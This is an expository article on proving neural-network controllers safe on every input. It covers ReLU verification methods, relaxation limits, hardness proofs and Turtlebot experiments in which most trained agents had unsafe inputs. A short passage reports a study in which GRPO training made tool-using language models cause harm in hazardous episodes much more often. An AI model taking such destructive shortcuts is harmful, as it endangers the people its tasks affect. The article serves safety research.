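# Adversarial Inputs and the Difficulty of Certifying Trained Networks as Safe on Every Input

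## What it means for a network to be safe on every input

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which training sets using examples or trial and error. Networks recognise images, steer robots and operate software. Engineers mostly judge them by running them on many test inputs and counting the errors, but this doesn't show what a network does on inputs nobody tried. Even very accurate networks can fail on adversarial inputs, which differ only slightly from inputs they handle correctly. Researchers in neural network verification try to prove how a network behaves on every input, instead of testing a sample.

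It is an open question how often such a proof exists. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) claim in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a network controlling an agent is unlikely to act safely on every input it could receive, even when the task is simple. Whether they are right depends on what "every input it could receive" and "safe" mean, and both have exact definitions.

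### Networks, policies and input domains

Most of the evidence concerns feed-forward networks with ReLU units. Numbers enter at an input layer and pass through further layers in one direction. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant called a bias, and applies an activation function to the result. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) gives the formula for a whole layer as V_i = ReLU(W_i V_{i−1} + B_i), where V_i holds the layer's values, W_i its weights and B_i its biases. Training changes only the weights and biases. After training, the network is a fixed function made of flat pieces, which meet wherever some unit switches between zero and a positive value.

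When a network controls an agent, the function from the agent's observations to its actions is called a policy. In *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022) trained policies for the Turtlebot 3, a small wheeled robot that had to reach a target without a map. Their network has nine inputs (seven distance readings from laser sensors, the angle to the target and the distance to it), two layers of 16 ReLU units, and three outputs for the actions FORWARD, LEFT and RIGHT. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries actions without being given the correct ones in advance and receives a numerical reward r_t after each step. A training algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the expected total reward, E[Σ γ^t · r_t], where E is an average over possible runs and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The Turtlebot received +1 for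 reaching the target, −1 for a collision and a small reward for each bit of progress, with 0.001 subtracted at every step to discourage delay.

The input domain is the set of inputs the network may receive. It is usually a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each input variable, such as 0 to 1 for a rescaled distance reading. Even a box with only one variable contains infinitely many points, so tests cannot cover them all.

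Whether a network needs to be safe on the whole box depends on what it is used for. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, reasonably object that the inputs a network meets in operation usually fill only a small part of its input space, and they see no reason to require any particular behaviour elsewhere. This is hard to dispute for images, because most combinations of pixels are meaningless noise (Albarghouthi, 2021, *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*) and it doesn't matter how a network labels noise. However, the realistic part of the input space rarely has a mathematical definition that a verifier could use. The objection is also much weaker for a robot with a few distance sensors, since Amir and colleagues argue that a robot without a map can encounter any arrangement of obstacles, and hence any sensor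 reading.

### Safety properties and the two answers

A safety property is a rule of the form "for every input in this set, the output must not be in that set". *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Amir and colleagues, 2024) makes such a rule checkable by splitting it into two conditions. The precondition P defines the inputs to which the rule applies, and the postcondition Q describes the forbidden outputs. Given a network N, a verifier looks for an input x for which P(x) and Q(N(x)) both hold. If it returns SAT, short for "satisfiable", such an input exists and the network violates the property. The verifier then supplies the input as a counterexample. If it returns UNSAT, it has proved that no such input exists.

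(Conventions differ here. Albarghouthi and Cordeiro and colleagues let Q stand for the wanted output, so that a counterexample satisfies P and violates Q. The content of the rule is the same.)

A sound verifier never proves a false property, and a complete one always reaches an answer if it has enough time. In one collision property for the Turtlebot, P caps the reading of the sensor that faces the obstacle, at a value low enough that a step forward would cause a collision. P also sets lower limits on the other sensor readings, so that the robot has room to turn, and on the distance to the target, since a robot at the target does not need to move. Q is the choice of FORWARD. An UNSAT answer rules out FORWARD for every obstacle position that satisfies P.

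Whole-domain safety means that a stated property holds for every input in the input domain. A proof of it covers only that property. A policy proven never to drive into an obstacle straight ahead may still circle on the spot forever if no property rules that out. Albarghouthi agrees with those in the field who think writing the right properties is harder than proving them.

### A robot with one sensor

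For example, a robot might have a single distance sensor whose reading d lies between 0 and 1. Its network has one unit, which outputs ReLU(10d − 1.9), and the robot moves forward whenever this output is above 0. Under the safety property, the robot must not move forward when d is at most 0.2. So P is "d lies between 0 and 0.2", and Q is "the output is above 0".

The output is positive exactly when 10d exceeds 1.9, that is, when d exceeds 0.19. For readings above 0.19 and up to 0.2, the robot moves when it must not. A verifier would return SAT, possibly with the counterexample d = 0.195, where the output is 0.05. The unsafe interval is 0.01 wide, or 1% of the input domain.

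If we test the robot on 100 readings drawn uniformly at random, each reading misses the strip with probability 0.99, so the unsafe robot passes every test with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. Getting that probability below 5% takes 299 tests. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives the general rule that showing a failure rate to be below ε takes at least 1/ε trials. For any small ε, exactly 1/ε trials will miss a failure of that frequency about 37% of the time. The paper uses the example of a car that must not crash more than once in 100 million miles, which would have to be driven at least 100 million miles to show that it meets this standard.

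Real test inputs are also not drawn evenly from the box. They come from runs in which the robot follows its policy, so a strip that fills 1% of the box may come up in far more than 1% of the steps, or in none.

This network is easy to repair. Changing 1.9 to 2 makes the output positive only when d exceeds 0.2. The verifier then returns UNSAT, so the network is safe on its whole domain.

### Local robustness is a different question

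Much of the literature on verification concerns a narrower property than safety on every input. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, call a network δ-locally-robust at an input x₀ if every x within distance δ of x₀ gets the same label as x₀. This property covers only one small neighbourhood. Local robustness at another input requires a separate check, and there are infinitely many inputs.

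Neither local robustness nor whole-domain safety implies the other, as the one-sensor robot shows. At d = 0.195 the original network is locally robust for δ = 0.004, because the robot moves forward, wrongly, at every reading from 0.191 to 0.199. The repaired network is safe everywhere, yet at d = 0.2 it is not locally robust for any δ, since the slightest increase in the reading sets the robot moving. A useful policy must have such a point, because it has to change its action somewhere. Katz and colleagues also define a global form of robustness, which requires that any two inputs in a region that are within δ of each other receive confidence scores that differ by less than ε. This is much harder to prove, but it still compares the network's outputs with one another and not with a rule about what is safe.

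Even within a small neighbourhood of an input, random sampling can suggest far more robustness than a verifier can prove. Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, trained small classifiers on pictures of clothes and of traffic signs. Robustness held at either all or more than 98% of the random points they drew close to the images, depending on the definition of robustness. For the networks with ordinary training, the verifier Marabou confirmed robustness around at most 1.5% of the test images.

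The meaning of "adversarial input" has shifted between these two questions. For Katz and colleagues, it is a correctly classified input after a slight change that makes the network misclassify it. *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs* starts from that meaning, but Corsi and colleagues then measure the percentage of the domain on which an agent breaks the safety property, whether or not a correctly handled input lies close by. "Unsafe input" is the clearer name for a point where the agent breaks the property. Suppose that an attacker can shift the robot's reading by at most 0.002. The attacker can change a true reading of 0.189, at which the robot rightly stands still, to 0.191, at which it drives off. The changed reading is an adversarial input in the narrow sense. The attacker cannot produce a reading of 0.195 from any input the network handles correctly, but that reading is still unsafe, and a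 wall at that distance can produce it without an attacker.

### Why training on average reward leaves rare failures

For two separate reasons, training often fails to remove such strips, even though the agent loses reward when it collides.

An input that never appears in training contributes nothing to the average loss that training minimizes. The network handles that input with weights fitted to other inputs, so whether the result is safe is a matter of luck. Raising the penalty for a collision changes nothing if no collision occurs during training. Cordeiro and colleagues likewise count robustness among the properties that networks cannot learn from data alone, because it concerns inputs outside the data.

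Failures that do come up may be too rare to matter to the average. Uesato and colleagues studied a simulated humanoid that fell about once in 110,000 episodes after training for 300,000. At that rate, it would fall roughly three times in another 300,000 episodes, which is very little to learn from. Caution can also lower the average reward. On the Turtlebot's reward scale, an extra step subtracts 0.001, while a collision in place of an arrival subtracts about 2. Leaving discounting and the reward for progress aside, a habit that adds one step to every run raises the average only if it prevents more than one collision in 2,000 runs. Below that rate, the policy that sometimes crashes has the higher average and is therefore the correct choice for an algorithm that maximises the average.

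Dong, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TAP*, found this effect in language models that carry out tasks with software tools. They trained the models with GRPO, a common method that compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces those with above-average reward. In a toy problem with two choices, where the risky one usually earned more reward but ended in catastrophe one time in ten, GRPO learned to take the risk. They then used harmless requests in which a hidden hazard occasionally made the direct route destructive. On one benchmark, training raised the share of hazardous episodes that ended in harm from 31.2% to 86.3% for the model Qwen3-8B. Multiplying the negative rewards by 4 or 8 did not solve the problem, because GRPO rescales rewards within each group of attempts, which cancels most of the increase. Without the rescaling, a larger penalty could be enough to discourage the risk.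 A method that gives the worst attempts far more weight reduced the 86.3% to zero, but on a second benchmark the same model still did harm in 66.5% of hazardous episodes. Unlike the robot's wall, these hazards were not visible in the request, so the failures are not unsafe inputs in the strict sense, but frequent gains outweigh rare harm in the average in the same way.

### The claim of June 2024

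*Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* concludes that a model that is "always" safe across its entire input domain is "unlikely" to be found, even for "relatively simple tasks". It bases this on a set of trained agents, some of which had no collisions in 100 trials even though a verifier returned SAT for them, meaning that an unsafe input exists. The paper proposes adding a shield, a separate program that overrides dangerous actions while the agent runs.

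"Unlikely" does not mean impossible. The repaired one-sensor network is safe on every input, and so is a robot that never moves. The claim is interesting only for networks that also do their job, and it concerns what training tends to produce, not what could exist. It is easy to run together three propositions that different kinds of evidence support or undermine:

1. Most trained networks have unsafe inputs.
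2. Proving that a network has none is too costly in many cases.
3. So, in practice, no certificate covers the whole domain.

Checking many trained agents provides evidence about how common unsafe inputs are, but if the agents are small, it provides little evidence about how much computation verification requires. Even if nearly all networks fail, a developer can train several hundred and keep one that passes, so frequent failures alone do not imply that certificates will be absent. A finished proof for a single useful network refutes the third proposition as a claim about all networks, but not as a claim about most. A verifier can return SAT after finding one counterexample, whereas to return UNSAT it must rule out every input in the region. It may therefore run out of time on a network that is safe.

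## How a verifier checks a whole region, and why the cost grows

A verifier can check a whole region without running the network on each input. It can compute limits that the output never exceeds anywhere in the region, or treat the network as a system of equations and search for a solution that breaks the property. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) draw this distinction for trained policies in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*. Many current tools combine the two approaches.

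A network with two units is enough to show how each method works. It takes a distance reading d and outputs f(d) = ReLU(d) − ReLU(d − 0.1). The verifier must prove that f(d) is at most 0.15 for every d between 0 and 0.2. This is true because f(d) rises with d until d = 0.1 and then stays at 0.1.

### Interval bounds

The method that needs the least computation replaces every number in the network with a lower and an upper limit. Since d lies in [0, 0.2], ReLU(d) does too. The second unit's input, d − 0.1, lies in [−0.1, 0.1], so its output lies in [0, 0.1]. Subtracting the second output from the first gives f(d) a lower limit of 0 − 0.1 = −0.1 and an upper limit of 0.2 − 0 = 0.2. The proof fails because the upper limit is above 0.15.

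Nothing is wrong with the network. For f(d) to reach 0.2, the first unit would have to output 0.2, which requires d = 0.2, and the second would have to output 0, which requires d to be at most 0.1. Interval arithmetic misses this conflict because it treats the units as if each had its own input. It is still sound, because the true output always lies inside the computed interval. An upper limit of 0.15 or less would have proved the network safe, but we can't conclude anything about its safety from a higher one.

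### Linear relaxation

The bounds become tighter if the verifier keeps a record of how each unit's output depends on its input. If the value z that enters a ReLU has the same sign throughout the region, the unit is stable: it outputs either z or 0, and the verifier can treat it exactly. If z ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u, the graph of the ReLU has a bend in it. The triangle relaxation encloses that graph in the smallest possible triangle, which three inequalities describe for the output y:

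y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

In the example, the first unit is stable and equals d. For the second, z = d − 0.1 lies between l = −0.1 and u = 0.1, so y is at least 0, at least d − 0.1 and at most d/2. The output d − y is therefore at most d − (d − 0.1) = 0.1 and at least d − d/2 = d/2, which is never negative. These bounds, [0, 0.1], are exact and prove the property in one step.

In a larger network, a verifier can find the highest output that all the triangles together allow by solving a linear program (maximising a linear expression under linear inequalities). Solving one for every unit is slow. Faster tools keep a single lower line per unit, y ≥ αz, with a slope α between 0 and 1, and pass these lines from layer to layer. The upper limit in the example then becomes 0.2 − 0.1α, so the proof fails with α = 0 and succeeds with any α of at least 0.5. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which won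 the 2026 competition for such tools, improves its bounds by gradient ascent, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

### Branch and bound

If the bounds are too loose, a verifier can cut the region into parts and bound each part separately. It keeps cutting only where it has no proof yet. Even plain interval bounds succeed on the example in this way:

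| Range of d | ReLU(d) | ReLU(d − 0.1) | Bounds on f(d) | At most 0.15? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 0.2] | [0, 0.2] | [0, 0.1] | [−0.1, 0.2] | not proved |
| [0, 0.1] | [0, 0.1] | [0, 0] | [0, 0.1] | proved |
| [0.1, 0.2] | [0.1, 0.2] | [0, 0.1] | [0, 0.2] | not proved |
| [0.1, 0.15] | [0.1, 0.15] | [0, 0.05] | [0.05, 0.15] | proved |
| [0.15, 0.2] | [0.15, 0.2] | [0.05, 0.1] | [0.05, 0.15] | proved |

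The three parts [0, 0.1], [0.1, 0.15] and [0.15, 0.2] cover the whole region, so the property holds everywhere.

The verifier needs more slices when the network is safe by a smaller margin. To the right of d = 0.1, interval bounds give a slice of width w an upper limit of 0.1 + w. Proving that f(d) is at most 0.15 therefore takes two such slices, while proving that it is at most 0.101 takes a hundred. In fact f(d) is at most 0.1, but interval bounds can't prove this with any finite number of slices.

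Verifiers avoid this problem by splitting on units as well as inputs. One case assumes that the second unit is active (d is at least 0.1) and the other that it is inactive. In each case the network is a linear function, which a linear program can bound exactly. α,β-CROWN builds such splits into its bounds. It also adds cutting planes, which are extra inequalities that tighten the relaxation. For smaller networks, it can use a solver for mixed integer programs, in which some variables must be whole numbers.

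### Constraint solving

A verifier can also search for an unsafe input by splitting on units. In the example, it looks for a d with f(d) above 0.15. If the second unit is inactive, f(d) = d, and d is at most 0.1. If the unit is active, f(d) = 0.1. Neither case allows a value above 0.15, so the verifier returns UNSAT.

A network with n ReLUs has up to 2^n combinations of active and inactive units. *Reluplex*, the method of Katz and colleagues, is designed to avoid checking them all. It represents each ReLU's input and output as separate variables and at first allows values that don't satisfy the ReLU function. The simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear programs, then repairs the violations one at a time.

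Katz and colleagues demonstrate this on a network with two hidden units, whose output equals its input for inputs between 0 and 1. They ask whether the output can lie between 0.5 and 1. All variables start at 0, so the output is too small and Reluplex raises it to 0.5. The output is the sum of the two units, so one of them has to output 0.5. For that, the unit's input must be 0.5, so the network's input must also be 0.5. The other unit then receives −0.5 and correctly outputs 0, since its input is negative. Every constraint holds, and the answer is SAT, with 0.5 as the input. Reluplex did not have to split on either unit. In their experiments, Reluplex split on a unit only after five attempts to repair it.

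General-purpose solvers did badly without such a method. Katz and colleagues gave five of them eight simple questions about aircraft collision-avoidance networks, with four hours for each question. Two solved none, and the best solved three. Reluplex answered all eight, each in at most 93 seconds. But it calculates with rounded numbers, so a rounding error could in principle invalidate a proof. Katz and colleagues measured the accumulated error at regular intervals and reset the equations when it grew too large, but they did not consider this a guarantee of soundness. Marabou, which the clothes and traffic-sign experiments used, began as a from-scratch re-implementation of Reluplex, according to *Marabou 2.0* (2024).

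### Counting boxes

The simplest way to cover a whole domain is to cut the range of every input into equal slices. With ten slices per input, two inputs give 100 boxes, the Turtlebot's nine inputs give a billion, and the 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 colour image give 10^150528. Cases can also be counted as combinations of active and inactive ReLUs. The Turtlebot's network has 32 ReLUs, so it has at most 2^32, or about 4.3 billion, combinations. A network with 300 ReLUs has up to about 2 × 10^90.

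In favourable cases, real verifiers need far fewer steps. They don't split a large box if its bounds already settle the question. Stable units need no split, and each split narrows the ranges of other units, which often makes those stable too. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10% of the units often made it unnecessary to split the rest. For images, verifiers usually check only a small neighbourhood of one picture, where many units never switch.

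The collision-avoidance networks show how much work can be avoided. They come from ACAS Xu, a prototype system for drones, and each has five inputs and 300 ReLUs. To prove that a network never outputs "clear of conflict" in certain encounters with an aircraft straight ahead, Reluplex needed an average of 570 splits and five minutes per network. Another property limits the score for "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved it for 41 networks, with an average of about 37,000 splits and 2.7 hours each, but ran out of time on the other four. All 45 networks have the same number of inputs and units, so size alone does not determine how much work a proof takes.

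### What relaxations cannot prove

Splitting takes most of the computation, so a relaxation tight enough to make it unnecessary would help, but several theorems limit when this is possible.

The limits are most severe for interval bounds. In *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) consider points spaced 2 apart on a line, with alternating labels. A network should give each point's label to its whole neighbourhood, up to the midpoints between the points. With only three points, interval bounds fail to prove any ReLU network that does this correct on at least one neighbourhood. For networks with one hidden layer, the problem remains even with gaps between the neighbourhoods. If there are nine points and each neighbourhood has radius 0.5, interval bounds cannot prove any such network correct on all nine neighbourhoods, although networks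 that classify them all correctly exist.

The triangle relaxation is better but fails in a similar way. A network can compute the larger of two numbers x₁ and x₂ with a single ReLU, as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). When both inputs are between 0 and 1, the output is at most 1, but the triangle gives an upper limit of 1.5. Redesigning the network would not help, because *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) proves that no finite ReLU network computes this function in a form that the triangle relaxation bounds exactly. The triangle is the tightest relaxation that constrains each unit's input and output separately from other units, so the result covers every such method.

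This single-neuron barrier also appears in practice. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019), Salman, Yang and colleagues used more than 22 years of processor time to compute the best bounds that such methods can give for classifiers of handwritten digits and small photographs. An attack that searches for misclassified inputs gives an upper bound on a network's robustness, and a verifier gives a lower bound. Even the best bounds from these methods did not significantly narrow the gap between the two. The limit applies to one family of methods, and *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) got past it by introducing a tighter relaxation for single neurons and a fast algorithm that beat the strongest possible algorithm of the older kind.

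Multi-neuron relaxations go further by describing several units together. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) shows that a fairly weak one already bounds the maximum of two numbers, x₁ and x₂, exactly. It adds the inequality that the ReLU's output is at most 1 − x₂, so the maximum, x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), is at most 1.

Even so, no relaxation of this kind is exact for all networks. Mao and colleagues give an example in which the first layer can output the pairs (2, 0) and (0, 2) but never their midpoint (1, 1). Relaxations are convex, so one that includes two points also includes every point on the line between them, in this case (1, 1). The rest of the network outputs |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1| for a pair (u₁, u₂), which is at least 1 for every pair that can occur but 0 at (1, 1). A relaxation that handles one layer at a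 time therefore cannot prove that the output stays above 0, however many units it considers together. The error can be arbitrarily large, and a relaxation that handles any fixed fraction of the layers together, short of all of them, still fails on some network.

Multi-neuron relaxations recover exactness in two ways that single-neuron relaxations cannot match. First, if extra units carry a copy of the input through to the last layer, the network computes the same function as before and the tightest layer-by-layer relaxation bounds it exactly, though this may take a lot of computation. Second, they reduce the splitting in branch and bound. With single-neuron relaxations, branch and bound may have to solve at least as many subproblems as there are combinations of active and inactive units in the region. With multi-neuron relaxations, it never has to solve more than that number and sometimes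 needs far fewer. Mao and colleagues conclude that relaxations cannot replace branch and bound and should be used within it.

### Why no known method is fast on every network

Complexity theory gives a strong reason to doubt that a cleverer algorithm could avoid both loose bounds and endless splitting. A problem belongs to the class NP if every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. NP-complete problems are the hardest in this class, because a fast algorithm for any one of them would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such an algorithm, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

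Katz and colleagues argued that finding an unsafe input of a ReLU network is NP-complete, by translating another NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into it. A 3-SAT formula has variables that are true or false and a list of clauses such as "a or not b or c", and the question is whether some choice of values makes every clause true. In the translation, each variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and "not b" becomes 1 − b. Each clause becomes

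1 − ReLU(1 − sum of its literals),

where the literals are its three entries, here a, 1 − b and c. If all three are 0, the result is 1 − 1 = 0. If at least one is 1, the ReLU outputs 0 and the result is 1. The network adds up the results for all m clauses. Its output reaches m exactly when every clause is true, so if Q is "the output is m", an unsafe input is a solution of the formula.

This works only if the inputs are 0 or 1. If every input is 0.5, every clause has the sum 1.5 and counts as true, even in a formula that has no solution. The network therefore needs a further part that rejects intermediate values. Sälzer and Lange showed in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022) that the test Katz and colleagues proposed for this, with its intended small tolerance, accepts every number between 0 and 1. A suitable replacement is x − ReLU(2x − 1). It equals x up to x = 0.5 and 1 − x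 after that, so on [0, 1] it is zero only at 0 and 1. Sälzer and Lange used the negative of this function, and the theorem still holds.

Sälzer and Lange also closed a gap in the other half of the proof. Katz and colleagues had not ruled out that an unsafe input might take too many digits to write down to serve as a certificate. Sälzer and Lange instead used a list of which units are active, from which a linear program can quickly find the input. So if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, verification takes polynomial time, however many inputs the network has. Without any ReLUs, the problem reduces to linear programming, as *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) explains.

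Hardness does not require a deep network. For a formula with n variables and m clauses, Sälzer and Lange built a network with one hidden layer of 2n + m ReLUs, which computes

Σᵢ [ReLU(½ − xᵢ) + ReLU(xᵢ − ½)] − Σⱼ ReLU(1 − sum of the literals in clause j).

For inputs between 0 and 1, the first sum is at most n/2 and reaches it only if every input is 0 or 1. The second sum is zero only if every clause is true. So the output can reach n/2 if and only if the formula has a solution.

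Counting the unsafe inputs is harder still. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) proves that this is #P-complete, meaning it is as hard as counting the solutions of a 3-SAT formula. The proof uses the same translation, and with the corrected test for 0 and 1, each solution of the formula corresponds to exactly one unsafe input. A verifier may therefore find one unsafe input quickly but take far longer to count them all, which is why Corsi and colleagues point to algorithms that estimate the number.

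### Small, narrow and noisy networks

These proofs use networks whose number of inputs grows with the formula. A controller with a few sensors is easier in one sense, because having fewer inputs lowers the limit on how many linear pieces its network can have. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) considers a network with d inputs, ℓ layers including the output layer, and at most n units in each hidden layer. The number of linear pieces grows at most like n^((ℓ−1)d), and an algorithm can go through them all in roughly that time. With one hidden layer of 100 units, n^((ℓ−1)d) is 10,000 for two inputs and 10^18 for nine. Froese and colleagues proved that no algorithm can do essentially better in general if 3-SAT takes exponential time, as most researchers assume.

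Verification can be hard even for a network with a single input, if the network is deep. Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, showed that verification is NP-complete for networks with one input between 0 and 1 and only four units in each layer. They encode the truth values of a formula's variables as the base-4 digits of one number, using 1 for true and 3 for false. For example, "true, false" becomes 1/4 + 3/16 = 0.4375. One part of the network outputs zero only for numbers very close to such a code, and later layers read off the digits and check the clauses. The problem is easy with one unit per layer, and its difficulty with two or three is still unknown. A robot with one distance sensor could therefore have a network that is intractable to verify, though the network would need many layers.

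For these narrow networks, proving that a property holds on every input is coNP-complete, a result that also appears in *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026). Problems in coNP are those whose "no" answers have short proofs. An unsafe input is a short proof that a network is unsafe, but nobody knows of a kind of safety proof that is similarly short for every safe network. Even estimating the worst output to within a small fixed error is NP-hard. If a network receives its own output as its next input, with no limit on the number of rounds, no algorithm can compute the worst output, even approximately.

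All these theorems concern the worst case. They show that no algorithm is fast on every network unless P = NP, meaning that every problem in NP has a fast algorithm. Their proofs rely on networks designed to encode a logical puzzle, and there is no reason to expect training to produce such networks. The simplex algorithm is a well-known example of how worst cases can mislead. It can take exponential time on specially constructed problems, yet it is fast in practice. Researchers explained this by showing that the algorithm is fast on average once a little random noise is added to the numbers in a problem.

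The same explanation fails for neural networks, at least as a general guarantee. In *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, Soltanalian (2026) takes networks with one hidden layer and weights between −1 and 1, and adds random noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0005 to every weight and bias. The starting networks encode 3-SAT formulas that either have a solution or leave at least a tenth of their clauses false under every choice of values. The output lies above or below the safety limit by a margin that grows with the number of clauses m, so the noise reverses the answer with probability at most e^(−m/8). A verifier that was fast on average over the noise, whatever the starting network, would therefore give a fast randomised algorithm for 3-SAT. Soltanalian states that this does not show that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

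The theorems also do not determine how long it takes to verify a network of a given size. Corsi and colleagues infer from NP-completeness that verifying even small networks can be difficult. The four ACAS Xu timeouts show that it can be, but this does not follow from NP-completeness alone, which concerns how verification time grows as networks get larger. For the Turtlebot's 32 ReLUs, a verifier could in principle work through all 4.3 billion cases. Developers can also train a network to have tight bounds from the start, which the hardness proofs do not take into account.

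## How many trained agents pass an exhaustive check

The Turtlebot's networks are small enough for a verifier to answer most questions about them, so Amir and colleagues could count how many of 780 trained agents were unsafe on at least one input. Their results support the June 2024 claim but rule out a stronger version of it.

### 780 controllers for one robot

Amir and colleagues used three training algorithms. DDQN learns to estimate the future reward of each action, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. Reinforce adjusts the policy directly to make actions that led to high rewards more likely. PPO does this too, but it uses a second network to estimate future rewards and limits how far one update can change the policy.

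Each algorithm had 52 training runs, each starting from a different seed (the number that fixes a network's random starting weights). Five snapshots from each run gave 260 agents per algorithm. All of them had a success rate of at least 96% during training, so their ordinary performance gave no reason to prefer one to another.

The verifier Marabou then checked six properties of each agent. In the first collision property, the sensor pointing straight ahead reads between 13.5 and 18.5 centimetres and the other six read at least 20. One step forward covers 5 centimetres, and an agent that chooses FORWARD here hits the obstacle within two steps. Two more properties cover obstacles 30 degrees to the left and right.

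The other three properties rule out turning on the spot forever. The sensors are 30 degrees apart and the robot turns by 30 degrees at a time, so after a turn each sensor has its neighbour's previous reading, except the one at the edge, which has a new reading. This lets the verifier connect several copies of the network in one query. If the robot turns right and then left, it returns to its old readings, and because it always responds the same way to the same input, it will alternate forever. A full circle takes twelve turns in one direction, so checking for one takes twelve copies of the network.

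Marabou usually answered the collision queries within seconds and the alternating-loop queries within minutes. The full circles usually took hours, and about 450 of those 1,560 queries ran into the 12-hour limit. These are the numbers of agents, out of 260 per algorithm, for which it found a violation:

| Property | DDQN | Reinforce | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision straight ahead | 248 | 254 | 197 |
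| Collision slightly to the left | 259 | 255 | 196 |
| Collision slightly to the right | 258 | 252 | 207 |
| **At least one collision property** | **260** | **256** | **236** |
| Alternating left and right forever | 260 | 145 | 214 |
| Circling left forever | 56 | 5 | 26 |
| Circling right forever | 56 | 120 | 30 |
| **At least one of the six** | **260** | **260** | **258** |

Of the 780 agents, 752 (96.4%) broke a collision property and 778 (99.7%) broke at least one of the six properties. Because of the timeouts, the true numbers for the full circles may be higher.

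The first total is more relevant to safety, since a robot that turns on the spot fails at its task but hits nothing. By that measure, 28 agents passed: 24 from PPO, four from Reinforce and none from DDQN. The choice of algorithm matters, even among agents that look equally good in training. If the three collision checks were independent, we would expect about three PPO agents to pass all of them, judging from its pass rates on each, but 24 did. An agent that is safe with obstacles on one side is evidently more likely to be safe with obstacles elsewhere.

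The 780 agents came from only 156 training runs, and snapshots of the same run resemble each other, so the agents are not independent attempts. The 28 successful agents must come from at least six runs and at most 28, so between 4% and 18% of the runs produced an agent that passed the collision checks. A developer who does a few dozen runs has a fair chance of getting such an agent.

Longer training did not reliably help. Amir and colleagues found cases in which an agent satisfied one of the two circle properties at one snapshot and broke it at a later one: 21 for DDQN, 10 for Reinforce and one for PPO.

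The figure of 28 is an upper limit because Marabou counted a violation only if FORWARD beat the other two actions by a set margin. For each algorithm, Amir and colleagues sampled about 4,000 ordinary decisions, measured the gap between the highest and second-highest output, and set the margin larger than 75% of these gaps. They did this to compare algorithms fairly when their outputs have different scales. But the robot drives forward whenever FORWARD has the highest output, however small its lead. Some of the 28 may therefore have unsafe inputs that the check did not count, and UNSAT is a weaker result here than it would be without the margin.

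Amir and colleagues also ran agents on a physical Turtlebot and confirmed that policies that had failed the check behaved badly. They report no counts for these trials, so the trials show that the failures can happen outside the simulator, but not how often.

### Searching for violations without a verifier

Verification takes much more computation than a gradient attack, which starts from one input and repeatedly changes it in the direction that most increases the score of a wrong action. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, call any such search for a counterexample "falsification" rather than verification, because it can find failures but cannot prove there are none.

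Amir and colleagues measured how much such a search misses. They ran the Basic Iterative Method, a popular gradient attack, on the three collision properties of all 780 agents, with the same margin as before. It found 1,421 violations, while Marabou found 2,126:

| Algorithm | Gradient attack | Verifier | Share found by the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDQN | 405 | 765 | 53% |
| Reinforce | 671 | 761 | 88% |
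| PPO | 345 | 600 | 58% |
| Total | 1,421 | 2,126 | 67% |

For someone choosing an agent, the failed searches matter more than the successful ones. The attack found no violation in 919 of the 2,340 queries, but Marabou found one in 705 of those 919, or 77%. In this experiment, a property that survived the attack was still much more likely to be false than true.

A stronger attack would probably have reduced the 33% shortfall, though even an excellent one cannot return UNSAT. This attack ran only once per query, starting from the centre of the allowed region and taking 40 steps of 0.01. That is enough to move a sensor reading from the middle of its range, 0.2 to 1, to either end, so the step limit was probably not the main problem. However, the attack followed a single path and could get stuck, and restarting from many random points is an obvious remedy. The 33% shortfall therefore shouldn't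 be assumed to hold for gradient attacks in general.

### What 100 clean trials prove

*Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which made the June 2024 claim, also describes a smaller experiment. The researchers trained more than 250 agents on each of two navigation tasks, using PPO for 500 episodes and changing only the seed, then picked the five best agents for each task.

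In the simpler task, Particle World, an agent crosses a two-dimensional arena with obstacles. Its network has eight inputs (the distance to the nearest obstacle in four directions, the agent's position and the target's position), two layers of 16 ReLUs and four outputs. The highest output determines the direction and length of the next step. The agent must never take a step longer than the distance to the obstacle in that direction. The five agents succeeded in 91.3% to 97.3% of trials and had no collisions in 100 random trials, but the verifier returned SAT for all five.

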